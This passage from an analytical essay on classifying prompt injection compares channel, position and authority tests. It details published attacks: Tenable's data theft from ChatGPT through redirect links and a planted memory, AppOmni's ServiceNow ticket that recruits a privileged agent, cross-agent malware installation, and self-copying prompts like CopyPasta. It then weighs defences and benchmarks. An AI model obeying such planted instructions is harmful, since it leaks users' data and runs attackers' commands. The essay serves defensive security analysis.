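In the demonstration, ChatGPT then sent the user's private information to the attacker by displaying images. OpenAI checked links but always accepted bing.com addresses, including tracking links that redirect to other sites. Nobody can alter those links to carry stolen data, so Tenable had Bing index one page for each letter of the alphabet and made ChatGPT spell out the data with the matching links. The user did not see the planted instruction, because ChatGPT's website failed to display part of the opening line of a code block.

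An instruction in the conversation lasts only as long as the conversation. Tenable therefore also used SearchGPT's output to make ChatGPT save a memory containing an instruction to leak data in every later reply. According to Tenable, ChatGPT's memories went at the end of the system prompt. A stranger's blog comment could thus lead to an instruction in the system prompt, alongside OpenAI's own.

The two tests classify the steps as follows:

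| Reading of the instruction | Immediate writer | Slot | Channel test | Position test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchGPT reads the page | The commenter | Data segment | Indirect | Indirect |
| ChatGPT reads its earlier reply | SearchGPT | The assistant's own turn | No label | Indirect |
| ChatGPT reads the memory in a later session | ChatGPT | System prompt | No label | Indirect |

If ChatGPT then passed the instruction to another agent as a task, the instruction would probably appear in that agent's user message and so count as direct under the channel test, even though the commenter has done nothing since posting the comment.

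The position test gives a consistent answer only if the investigator traces the instruction back to the commenter. The immediate writer is a model, which is neither the user nor a third party. The commenter is still the author, just as the author of a dictated letter is the person who dictated it, not the typist. This reasoning works for Tenable's attack, where the comment determined what SearchGPT would add. It works less well if a comment states only a goal and the model generates an instruction to achieve it, because the definition by Damianakis and Psounis requires the attacker to write the text.

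A message's signature does not prove who wrote its content. *MESA* (2026), a study of communication between agents, notes that authentication can establish who sent a message and that nobody changed it in transit, but not whether an attacker had compromised the sender or whether the content is true. An uncompromised agent can also pass on a falsehood. In a scheduling experiment in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), models refused to lie when their principals asked them to, but would relay a false statement that a malicious principal presented as fact.

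Tenable gives no success rates. It did most of the work on the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT and confirmed that several of the attacks still worked with GPT-5. It suggests that ChatGPT followed the instruction because it failed to identify SearchGPT as the source. That is plausible, but Tenable does not report trying the same instruction elsewhere in the conversation, so the result does not show that ChatGPT gave the instruction more weight because it appeared in the assistant's turn. Tenable reported all the flaws to OpenAI and worked with it to fix some of them. Tenable's separate advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, rated the memory flaw as medium severity and listed it as unpatched.

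### A ticket that recruits another agent

In Tenable's attack, the model that read the hostile text lacked access to the user's data and needed another model to get it. AppOmni, a security company, found a similar arrangement in ServiceNow, a platform companies use for support requests and other internal work. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can look for one another when they can't do a task themselves. By default, agents that a company deploys to the same chat channel join one team, where each agent can discover the others.

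ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout AppOmni's test. The researcher created a user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. As this user, the researcher filed a ticket with instructions in its description for any agent that read it. The agent was to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into the new one, and to find other agents if it could not do this alone. An administrator then started an agent that categorises tickets. It read the description and recruited a record-management agent, which could read and change records. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents run with the access rights of the person who started the interaction unless someone configures them differently, so the record-management agent had the administrator's rights. It copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

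AppOmni calls this a *second-order* injection. For the categorising agent, the ticket is an indirect injection under both tests. The record-management agent receives the instruction as a task from ServiceNow's own software. If that software puts tasks in the user message, the injection is direct under the channel test from that point on.

The position test has the same problem here as with agents that take requests from non-owners. The record-management agent's user is another program under one definition and the administrator under the other. If the administrator is the user, the attacker is a third party to both agents. The authority test is simpler to apply here because ServiceNow's access rules already specified who could read the confidential ticket. The attacker had no right to read it and obtained it through someone who did.

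ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. AppOmni agrees that the attack depends on configuration. It works only if the agents' tools run without supervision, and AppOmni recommends having a person approve each change to a record. (The company has a commercial interest in the subject: AppOmni (2025) announced a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents for such attacks.)

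In AppOmni's demonstration, the attacker gained a route from an agent that could only read and summarise tickets to one that could alter them. The demonstration does not establish that the record-management agent trusted the categorising agent more than it would have trusted the ticket, because AppOmni reports no trial in which one agent had both sets of tools and read the ticket itself. Such an agent might have done the same thing.

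### Do models trust other agents more than people?

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of trying to make an agent install malware on the computer it was running on, across 18 models. In the direct version, the user typed the malicious prompt. In the retrieval version, an innocent user asked a question, and the agent fetched a document in which the attacker had hidden the prompt in tiny white letters. In the peer version, a reading agent that could not run commands fetched the poisoned document and passed the command to a terminal agent that could.

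The researchers wrote six prompts, by combining three ways of packaging the malware with two persuasive messages, and tried each up to three times per model. They called a model vulnerable if the malware ran even once. That is a low bar, since a model could refuse 17 times out of 18 and still fail. Their detailed results also show which of the six prompts worked on each model, and a count of those gives the right-hand column:

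| Source of the command | Vulnerable models | Successful combinations of model and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 | About 74% |
| A retrieved document | 15 of 18 | About 58% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | About 81% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the prompts in the document, and Llama 4 resisted those from both the document and the user, but all three ran the malware when the request came from another agent. Claude Opus 4 complied with two of the six prompts from the user, one from the document and five from the other agent. The route made hardly any difference for other models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which complied with five prompts from the user, six from the document and five from the other agent.

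Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat peer agents as inherently trustworthy. They write that their design isolates trust between agents as the only relevant factor, but the wording and the system prompt also changed with the sender. In the direct and retrieval versions, the model saw the command with a message demanding immediate execution, written either with numbers in place of letters or with long stretches of capitals. The reading agent left this message out, so the terminal agent received only the command. A model may well refuse a command that comes with a suspicious demand and run the same command without it, whoever sends it. The terminal agent also had a different system prompt, which stated that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to send the command alone from a user, a document and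 an agent in turn, using the same system prompt each time.

A smaller test in the same study gives reason to doubt that trust explains everything. The researchers gave three of the models a tool that could only check whether a network address responds. All three could be made to append the malicious command to the address when the prompt came from a user or a document, but none did so when it came from another agent. The terminal agent took the address, which was all the tool needed, and dropped the rest. An agent that trusted its peer would presumably have passed everything along. With a more flexible tool for searching files, all three models complied with the other agent again.

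Lupinacci and colleagues offer another explanation, that a model treats having a tool as permission to use it. In the direct version, five models identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway.

Later experiments have varied the sender more carefully, though none repeats this one exactly. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) delivered the same false claim either as a sub-agent's tool result or as a message from a peer, with a sample of 180. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted the claim from the peer but did accept it from the sub-agent. However, the test used a false claim, not a command. Like Victor's lie about the price tables, a false claim can mislead a model without being an injection, and a model that believes its sub-agent's claims might still refuse its commands.

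The same work found that harm increased as the sub-agent became weaker relative to the orchestrator, and that there was almost none when the two were equally strong. This suggests that a strong orchestrator can lose some of its protection by letting a weaker model read hostile material for it.

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) set the level of trust between agents at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Over 1,488 chains of interaction, excessive disclosure increased with the trust level, but the effect varied by scenario. The rate rose from 0 to 0.75 and then to 1 in one scenario, and stayed at 0 in another. Trust can therefore change what agents reveal to each other, but the experiment measured disclosure, and an explicit trust level is different from an assumption that a model makes unprompted.

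The identity a sub-agent displays can also affect how an orchestrator treats it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, gave each orchestrator four sub-agents, one with a risky goal, and changed the identities they displayed. Swapping the labels that showed whether a sub-agent belonged to the orchestrator's own model family nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response. In runs where another sub-agent contradicted that response, the orchestrator still acted on it 72.0% of the time on average. Across all 27,826 valid runs, this happened only 760 times, and it did not always lead to harm. Kimi-K2.6 acted on the contradicted response every time in one setup, yet its score for final harm was lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so 48.6% of the time.

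An attacker who can change such a label does not need to write a hostile instruction. The risky sub-agent's report appears in the same slot under either name, so the channel test cannot detect the change. Mao and colleagues tried three defences and found that hiding the identities helped most consistently.

These problems also occur in current models. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) ran five current models in 108 replications of reported incidents. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of the sessions that reproduced an incident, compared with 0% to 1% of the matched controls. One replication involves many agents, but others don't involve text passed between models, such as one in which an agent deleted a user's cloud files. The rates therefore show that agents still repeat known failures, but they don't measure how often agents obey each other.

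### Instructions that copy themselves

An instruction that one model passes to another can include an instruction to keep passing it on. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) traces this idea to two works from 2024. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari showed that a malicious prompt could replicate from one agent to the next in a multi-agent system. Cohen and colleagues built Morris II, named after an early internet worm, which spread between email assistants. An assistant that read an infected email could include the hostile text in its own messages, where another assistant would later retrieve it.

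Lee and Tiwari also proposed a defence, *LLM tagging*, which marks text as the output of a model so that later agents will not execute untrusted instructions in it. Lupinacci and colleagues object that the spread in *Prompt Infection* depended on the agents' surroundings as well as the messages between them, so it is hard to tell how much the messages contributed.

In *Prompts Gone Viral*, written for the security company HiddenLayer, Yeung (2025) argues that Morris II was less effective in practice than its success rates suggested. People usually check the emails that an assistant drafts, and an email assistant can do little damage beyond leaking data. Yeung chose coding assistants as a better host because other people are likely to run their output.

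Yeung's attack, CopyPasta, starts with a comment in a repository's README file, the introductory page that most projects have. The comment, which is invisible when the page is displayed normally, is worded as a software licence that developers must copy into every file. When Yeung asked the coding assistant Cursor to start a project from the infected template, Cursor created a new README with the same hidden comment. It also added a line of the attacker's code, which in the demonstration only contacted a website. Yeung attributes the success partly to coding assistants treating licences as important. Windsurf, Kiro and Aider also copied the comment.

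Suppose a colleague of the first developer opens the new project with another assistant. Both tests classify the injection as indirect, as they did for the original template. But the colleague sees a file from their own company, written by the first developer's assistant and presumably approved by the first developer. Chang and colleagues' source label could therefore change from untrusted to trusted after one copy. The first developer has passed on the injection without reading the comment, and the file's history lists that developer, not the attacker.

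Yeung demonstrated one round of copying and gave no rate of spread, so it is unknown how far CopyPasta would travel. It is easy to notice because it changes many files at once, and some assistants show the comment to the user, so a developer who reviews each change has a fair chance of stopping it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends the idea to worms that cross from one agent platform to another. The attacker in that paper can only place text where an agent may come across it, such as a group channel, a document or a web page.

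Writers disagree about whether injection between agents needs its own name. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) uses "prompt injection" mainly for text from external sources and "prompt infection" for text that may arise inside the system, for example through another agent. Damianakis and Psounis treat injection between agents as a new channel for familiar techniques. Their view fits the cases above better, because the text in Morris II and CopyPasta came from outside and a model inside the system only later passed it on. "Infection" usefully describes how an attack spreads, but if it replaced "injection" once a model repeated the text, the same attack would have two names.

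### A faulty summary

Sometimes a command arises inside the system without anyone planting it. Suppose the manager of a block of flats tells her assistant that the owner has asked her to end the cleaner's contract on Friday, but that she has not decided whether to do it. The conversation continues for weeks. When it becomes too long, the application has a model summarise the older messages, and one line of the summary reads, "End the cleaner's contract on Friday." On Friday the assistant reads this line and sends the cleaner a notice.

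The summarising model left out the owner and the manager's doubts, which were all that marked the sentence as a report, and so turned it into a command. As with the conference organiser's email, whether such a sentence is content or a command should depend on what the user wants done with it, and the manager's wishes had not changed.

This is not an injection under Damianakis and Psounis's definition, because there is no attacker and the owner was only talking to the manager. NIST's glossary also describes injection as an attack. OWASP's 2025 wording does not require an attacker and could be stretched to cover this case. The channel test can be used to record where the application put the summary, but the position test does not apply because there is no attacker to locate. There is a fault under the authority test, because the assistant treated the owner's wish as an order from the manager,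 and the owner has no authority over the manager's assistant.

There are reasons to call it an injection anyway. The assistant obeyed words from someone who was not entitled to instruct it, the manager is harmed as she would be by an attack, and the log might look the same. An owner who knew about the summaries could also cause the error deliberately, by sending the manager a letter worded so that a summary would probably leave out who sent it. That letter would contain nothing addressed to a model, and the attack would differ from the accident only in the owner's intention.

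That intention matters in practice, however. If a summariser makes this mistake once in 10,000 summaries, a developer might reasonably accept the risk, since the mistakes will fall at random and most will concern something trivial. An attacker would look for the wording that produces the mistake most often and use it where the result is worth the most, so the accidental rate does not show how often an attack would succeed. Calling the accident an injection would hide this difference and make it hard to explain why a summary that changed "Friday" to "Thursday" was not an injection too. The accident is better described as a loss of attribution, a fault that an injection can exploit. A summary that kept the words "the owner has asked" and "she has not decided" would prevent the accident and give an attacker less to exploit.

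## What the label decides in defences, tests and vulnerability reports

Most defences against prompt injection divide the context into text that the model may follow as instructions and text that it may only read. Designers differ on which side they put the user message. A developer who picks a defence because it stops "indirect injection" may therefore find that it protects users when the assistant fetches a hostile web page, but not when they paste the same page into the chat.

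### Training a model to rank its inputs

One approach is to train the model to give some slots priority over others. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They gave the system message the highest privilege, followed by the user message, the model's own outputs and then tool results.

The researchers trained the model on two kinds of examples. In the first, a lower-ranking instruction was compatible with the higher ones, and the model had to follow it. They made these examples by splitting a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and placing the parts at different levels. In the second, the lower-ranking instruction was incompatible, and the model had to answer as though it had never seen that instruction. They counted every instruction in a web page or tool result as incompatible. By their measure, the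 trained model's defence against system prompt extraction improved by 63%, though it also refused some harmless requests.

Wallace and colleagues describe user messages as "an end user's inputs to the model". Pasted text fits this description only because the user sent it, and the text of a prefilled link barely fits it at all. Both still rank above a web page, because the model can rank text only by the slot it arrives in. The model is also meant to disregard user instructions that are unrelated to the system prompt, such as a question about fluid dynamics to a car salesman bot. But an order to forward a message, written by a stranger and pasted in by the user, fits the purpose of an email assistant, so the ranking provides little basis for ignoring it.

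In a footnote, the same researchers advise developers of summarisers to put the task in the system message, with "third-party inputs provided separately in the User Message". A web page would then be in the user message, which has the second-highest priority. This is reasonable for a summariser, because the researchers also trained the model to ignore all instructions in the input for fixed tasks such as summarising. In an open-ended assistant, the same placement would give instructions in the page the same priority as the user's.

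This ranking places text written by the model one level above text from a web page, which is at the lowest level. Tenable's planted instruction therefore moved up a level when it passed from a web page into ChatGPT's reply, although the commenter who planted it had no more authority than before.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and gives serious violations more weight in training. With more levels, developers could rank quoted text below the request that accompanies it. The application would still have to find the quoted text and assign it to the lower level before the model read it.

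### How the user became trusted

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposed sending the model a prompt and data as two separate parts, much as Willison had wanted for GPT-3. A program marks the parts with reserved tokens and removes imitations of those markers from the data. The researchers train the model on ordinary examples and on examples where the data contains an extra instruction that the model has to ignore. On the Llama and Mistral models they tested, handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. An attack that searches automatically for effective strings of tokens still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%.

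The attacker in StruQ can change the data but "cannot modify the prompt". The developer writes the prompt, and the data often comes from the user. StruQ therefore covers the standard direct injection, in which a user types an instruction into a translation tool. Chen and colleagues exclude web chatbots because they think users are unlikely to mark which parts of their messages are instructions and which are data, as someone who pastes an article into a chat would have to do.

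*SecAlign*, a successor by Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), keeps this division, with instructions from a trusted designer and "data (from an untrusted user)". It also shows the model the wrong answer during training. Suppose the instruction is to provide a recipe for a dish, and the data reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The preferred answer, y₊, is an omelette recipe, and the rejected one, y₋, is about yoga. For an input x, training minimises this loss:

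L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls as the model favours the recipe over the yoga answer more than it did originally. The formula has no term for who wrote an instruction, so the model learns which instructions to ignore only from where the researchers put the extra one, which is always in the data part.

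The next version, *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), changed the user's status, stating that "system and user messages supply trusted instructions". It puts outside material in a new role called "input" and leaves malicious users out of scope. It also assumes that the agent knows how trustworthy each piece of text is and gives it the right role, which the paper says holds in most cases where the untrusted parts are external content.

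Both versions make sense for their intended applications. A translation tool should not follow instructions in the text it translates, whereas an agent that ignored its user's instructions would be useless. But a developer who knows only that both defend against "prompt injection" could easily choose the wrong one. If a developer followed the 2024 advice to put third-party text in the user message and then switched to a Meta-SecAlign model, every retrieved page would arrive in a role whose instructions the model was trained to follow.

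A pasted article and a prefilled message both get the same trust as text the user typed, unless the application moves them into the input role. The defence covers a sub-agent's report if the software that passes it on puts it in the input role, but not if the software puts it in the user message as a task.

Training can also teach a model to ignore legitimate instructions because of their position. SecAlign had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data. When Chen and colleagues applied this training to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, wherever that instruction appeared. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the model returned nothing. Moving about half of the training injections to the beginning of the data raised the share of completed tasks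 from 15.5% to 84.5%. Injections succeeded in 1.9% of cases, compared with 14.7% for the untrained model.

### Labels that travel with the data

System designs such as CaMeL and FIDES record where each piece of data came from and restrict what the agent can do with it, so they do not depend on the model ignoring hostile text.

In CaMeL, one model plans the work from the user's request, and a second processes untrusted material but cannot change the plan. This prevents a web page from adding a step, though the page can still supply a wrong fact. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. CaMeL labels inputs by where they came from and checks each use of a tool against a policy when the program runs.

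FIDES, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, gives data two labels, one for integrity (whether an attacker could have influenced it) and one for confidentiality (who may see it). When pieces of data meet, FIDES combines their labels with an operation called a join, written ⊔, which keeps the stricter restriction:

- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
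- {Ana, Ben} ⊔ {Ben, Carla} = {Ben}

The second line concerns confidentiality. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a text based on both.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email comes from an outsider and contains an order to forward the user's top email to an outside address. FIDES handles it in these steps:

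1. The user's request enters the context as trusted.
2. The mailbox tool returns the outsider's email with an untrusted label.
3. FIDES can keep the email in a variable, so that the model sees only the variable's name and the context remains trusted.
4. If the model needs a fact from the email, a separate model without tools can extract it in a fixed format, such as a date.
5. If the main model reads the email itself, the context becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks the message to the outside address even if the model tries to send it.

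With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With policies enforced, it also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every agent design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so the protection came from the policies' restrictions on actions.

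Costa and colleagues assume that user messages are "trusted and public". If the user pastes the outsider's email into the chat, the hostile order in it counts as trusted, so it doesn't trigger the policy. The model might still recognise the attack, but the guarantee no longer applies. Because user messages are also assumed to be public, a salary list that the user pastes would carry no confidentiality restriction, and the policy would not stop the agent from putting its contents into a web search.

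A prefilled link gets the same treatment, unless the application records that the message came from a link and labels it untrusted. Such a label would work better here than a rule about quotations, which fails when the whole message is forged. FIDES could then block consequential actions until the user confirmed them, without having to find a genuine request inside the message. However, Costa and colleagues warn that frequent confirmation requests tire users and leave room for social engineering.

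Labels are clearly better than slots at handling text written by models. FIDES carries labels through model calls, so a summary of an untrusted page is also labelled untrusted, even when it later appears as the assistant's own reply. But the label has to survive every transfer. Chang and colleagues point out that source-based controls can limit what an untrusted document does now, but don't cover a rule that it plants in memory for a later session unless the system also controls what enters memory and how it is retrieved. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines the corresponding problem between agents, where an injection stored in a database passes from one agent to another.

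### Which slots the benchmarks test

A defence that treats the user message as trusted can score well on many benchmarks because they put no attacks there. Chang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks as tests of indirect injection, in which the user's message supplies the legitimate task. In AgentDojo, the hostile text arrives in tool results. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 distinct attacks on an email assistant, WASP uses web pages, and Sleeper Memory uses documents designed to plant lasting memories. StepJack splits an attack across several pieces of outside content. A good score on any of the nine is not evidence that a defence would stop a hostile line that a user pastes into their message.

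The twenty datasets in PICorpus, the collection by Damianakis and Psounis, cover more ground. The table sorts them by setting and by the placement that the survey lists:

| Setting | Direct only | Indirect only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| General injection tests | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Documents, web pages and email | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Agents with tools | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Public competitions | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Half the datasets contain only indirect injections, but the five direct ones are much larger. They supply 282,133 of the 444,498 attack instructions, or about 63%. About 96% of those come from three competitions in which players typed attacks at a model. The players were the users and their text was in the user message, so these attacks are direct by both tests. A defence trained on them would get many examples of users attacking an application and few, if any, of users passing on text written by a stranger.

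Comparing the competitions' results by label can also be misleading. About 4.9% of the distinct attacks in the SaTML competition, which is direct, achieved their aim, compared with 1.4% in LLMail-Inject, which is indirect. The two competitions had different targets, defences and aims, so this difference does not show that the user message is three times as vulnerable. To measure the effect of the slot, researchers would have to move the same text from one slot to another and keep everything else the same.

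An invented example shows how much the missing slot can matter. Suppose a defence stops 95% of injections in data segments and none in user messages. If a share p of attacks arrives in user messages, the defence stops this share overall:

0.95 × (1 − p) + 0 × p

If p is 20%, the result is 76%, so 24% of all attacks get through. That is almost five times the 5% implied by the benchmark's 95%, which is correct only for data segments.

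A mismatch between labels can hide the gap. Suppose half of the attacks in user messages are strangers' texts that users pasted, and an analyst classifies past incidents by author. The analyst counts 90% of the attacks as indirect, multiplies by the benchmark's 95% and expects the defence to stop 85.5%. The defence still stops 76%, because the benchmark sorted attacks by slot, not author. Even the 76% assumes that attackers do not adapt, and those who learned about the gap would put more of their text in prompts for users to copy.

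Benchmarks also cover properties other than slot unevenly. Chang and colleagues' scheme has nine dimensions with two categories each, which gives 36 pairs of dimensions and 144 combinations of categories. The nine benchmarks together miss 19 of these combinations, or 13%. They miss 15 of the 36 combinations that pair two of the less common categories, such as hidden text with a delayed trigger.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether such gaps affect results. They took 40 AgentDojo cases in which GPT-5.6-Luna had resisted every attack without an added defence. They rewrote each case so that the injection depended on a condition, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of an action or answer, such as an amount to pay. The rewritten attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases without a defence, 2.5% with CaMeL and 20% with MELON, a defence that compares the agent's behaviour with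 and without the user's task.

With 40 cases, these rates correspond to seven, one and eight successes, so MELON's result is not good evidence that it made things worse. The undefended model's change from zero to seven is less likely to be chance. CaMeL's security also limited the agent's usefulness. The agent completed the user's task in only 27.5% of the rewritten cases, while with another defence, PromptArmor, it completed 90% of the tasks and three attacks succeeded.

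### What counts as a vulnerability

A company that receives a report of an injection first has to decide whether it is a security flaw. It can reasonably decline a report that a customer made a shop's chatbot print a silly sentence in the customer's own chat, because this harms nobody else. But if the company declines every report labelled "direct injection", it can also reject reports of real security flaws.

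Consider a link that opens a victim's assistant, fills in a message and sends it at once, after which the assistant passes a login code from the victim's email to whoever made the link. Three possible rules would treat a report of this attack as follows:

- A rule that excludes injections in the user message would reject it, because the hostile text is there.
- A rule that excludes injections written by the user would accept it, because the account holder did not write the message.
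- A rule that asks whether one person obtained another's data would accept it without using either label.

Companies have reacted differently to prefilled links. Microsoft and Anthropic fixed the flaws reported to them, while Perplexity dismissed LayerX's report because it saw no security impact. Perplexity and LayerX therefore disagreed about the harm rather than the label.

Once a company accepts a report, it has to decide how serious the flaw is. Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard that rates flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 adds a figure for impact to one for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw:

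exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user interaction

Suppose the attacker works over the internet (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77) and has no account on the system (0.85). The last factor is 0.62 if the victim has to do something and 0.85 if not. The prefilled link requires the victim to act, so its exploitability score is 2.835. If the flaw exposes confidential data but does no other damage, and its effects stay within the vulnerable system, the impact score is 3.595. The total is 6.430, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5, or "medium". The same theft without any action by the victim would score 7.5, or "high".

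The factor is the same whether the victim only clicks the link or also has to press Enter after reading the message, so the score is 6.5 either way. The second step matters a good deal to the user because it gives them a chance to notice the attack.

It is also unclear what counts as an action. In Zenity's attack through a shared document, for example, the victim only had to ask ChatGPT a question. A scorer would give a flaw like this one 7.5 if they saw the question as ordinary use, or 6.5 if they saw it as a required step.

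CVSS 4.0 separates passive interaction, in which the victim merely uses the system, from active interaction, in which the victim does something specific and deliberate with the attacker's material. Asking for a summary of an inbox that contains a hostile email would probably be passive. Pasting a stranger's prompt would be active, since the standard gives submitting a particular string to a web application as an example. This distinction is a better guide to severity than "direct" and "indirect" because it describes what the victim has to do. However, it does not measure how likely people are to do it, and many people paste prompts from forums without much thought.

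### When the logs look alike

Rozen (2026) argues in *Direct vs Indirect Prompt Injection* that the distinction stops being useful once the model has read the text. Rozen runs ARMO, a security vendor that sells software for monitoring agents, and the argument supports that product.

Rozen imagines a support agent that can export customer records. In one scenario, an attacker tells the agent in the chat to export all the records and send them to a partner's address. In the other, the attacker hides the same instruction in a support ticket, which the agent reads two days later. The logs differ at first, because the typed instruction belongs to an identifiable session and takes effect within seconds. After that, both logs show the same tool, the agent's own account, an approved destination and 2,400 exported records. No access rule has failed, since the agent had permission for every step.

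Rozen concludes from this that developers should use the entry path to decide where to filter text and which team is responsible, but should use the same controls for both attacks once the agent acts. For example, if an agent normally exports records twice a month, such a control would flag an export made at an unusual time and without a customer filter. It would work equally well against a pasted or prefilled instruction, which a defence that trusts the user message would miss.

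The argument is sound for stopping an attack in progress, although Rozen designed the two scenarios to end the same way and reports no measurements. Rozen goes too far in claiming that injected text has the same weight as the system prompt once in the context. Training on a hierarchy of instructions changes how often models obey text in different parts of the context, even if it does not make them reliable.

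The two attacks also need different repairs. After the export, the hostile ticket is still in the database, where another agent may read it, so someone has to find and remove it. Rozen recommends tagging text when it enters the context and carrying the tag from one agent to the next, which would make the ticket easier to find.

The session behind the typed order identifies only the person who sent it, who may not have written it. That person could have copied the order from a forum, in a prompt that promised faster support. If the company took the obvious step of suspending the account, it would be suspending someone the attacker had deceived, and the prompt would still be on the forum for other customers to copy.

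## Should the attacker's position define the category?

A label based on the attacker's position would help a company to avoid suspending a deceived customer, because it directs attention to the person who wrote the pasted prompt. The argument for letting position define the two categories has three steps:

1. A security category should show who acts against whom.
2. The attacker's position shows this, and the slot does not.
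3. An investigator can settle the attacker's position in every case.

Someone who gets their own assistant to talk like a pirate, against its developer's wishes, may not be wronging anyone. If a stranger uses the same words to get the same result from that person's assistant, the stranger has interfered with something that isn't theirs.

NIST's official taxonomy (2025) uses the position test and links each position to what the attacker can do. A direct attacker has *query access*, the ability to submit prompts to the system. An indirect attacker has *resource control*, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read, and the person harmed is often the system's main user. NIST's measures against direct attacks include banning users whose intentions appear malicious, which makes sense only if the user is the attacker.

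Even if every step is correct, the argument shows only that position is a better basis than the slot. Something else, such as the author's authority, might be better than both.

### Naming the attacker or placing a control

A developer deciding where to put a filter needs to classify attacks by where the text enters the model's input. The filter checks text in one part of the input without information about who wrote it, so the developer needs to know which parts attackers use. The attacker's identity matters more to people investigating an attack.

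Chang and colleagues apply this kind of standard in their taxonomy, including a property only if a change in it materially affects what a defence covers, for example because the defence would have to observe something else or intervene at a different point. The slot meets this standard, since some defences cover tool results but not the user message. The attacker's position meets it for some controls, such as account suspension, which works against a customer who types attacks but not against a stranger without an account.

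A defender of the position test could answer that police investigating arson also record what was burning, but do not name the crime after it. An investigator could record the slot in the same way and reserve "direct" and "indirect" for the attacker's position. This would work, but the defender would be conceding that the right basis for a category depends on its purpose. A category should show who acts against whom if it is used to decide whom to suspend, but it need not if it is used to decide where to place filters. Developers use the same two words for both purposes, so the defender still needs a reason to prefer one purpose over the other.

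### A user on both sides

The attacker's position shows who is acting, but often not who the attack is against. Under the position test, a customer who makes a shop's chatbot print a silly sentence and one who extracts somebody else's address are both direct attackers, although only the second has wronged anybody. The test therefore misses the difference that made such a category seem useful.

A user can also be both an accomplice and a victim in an attack. Suppose someone knowingly copies a jailbreak prompt from a forum to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. The prompt also contains a disguised line that makes the chatbot send the conversation to the prompt's author. The user is helping the author against the company that runs the chatbot, but is also the author's victim. Fraudsters like victims who believe they are cheating someone else because such people rarely complain, and this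 user would have to admit to the jailbreak in order to complain.

The position test classifies the whole prompt as the work of a third party. This is right for the disguised line, but it obscures the user's part in the jailbreak. The company has the same reasons to ban this user as a user who wrote their own jailbreak.

One way to fix the test is to classify each instruction separately and treat any words that users knowingly adopt as their own. The user is then responsible for the jailbreak and the stranger for the theft. However, the result then depends on what the user knew and wanted, which is harder to establish than who wrote the text. The test also gives no clear answer for the job seeker who read every line of a borrowed prompt, wanted the model to obey it and misunderstood what one line would do.

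### Cases without a settled position

An investigator might be unable to determine the attacker's position because the facts are hidden, or because even the full facts would not settle it. Hidden facts are not a serious objection to defining the category by the attacker's position. Doctors classify infections by the organism that causes them, even when the symptoms do not reveal it. Similarly, an investigator can keep a case open until evidence such as a forum post turns up.

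Other cases stay unclear even when all the facts are known. Nadia wrote a sentence in the planning document, and Victor changed the address in that sentence. A web page can state a hostile goal and leave a model to infer the instruction. The faulty summary of the cleaner's contract contained a command even though there was no attacker.

Some of these have reasonable answers. A category of attacks doesn't have to cover an accident. For the sentence with two authors, we can ask who decided on the harmful part, and that was Victor. The same question helps with the hostile goal, because the attacker decided what the model's text should achieve. But "author" then means something looser than the person who decided what the text says.

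Finding one definition of the user that works everywhere is harder. If only an agent's owner counts as its user, the researcher on Discord is a third party, which seems right. But a customer does not own the shop's chatbot either, so the standard example of a direct injection would become indirect. If the user is instead the person in whose name the request is made, the customer is a user again, but so is the researcher, and the label "direct" no longer shows that the researcher had no right to make the request.

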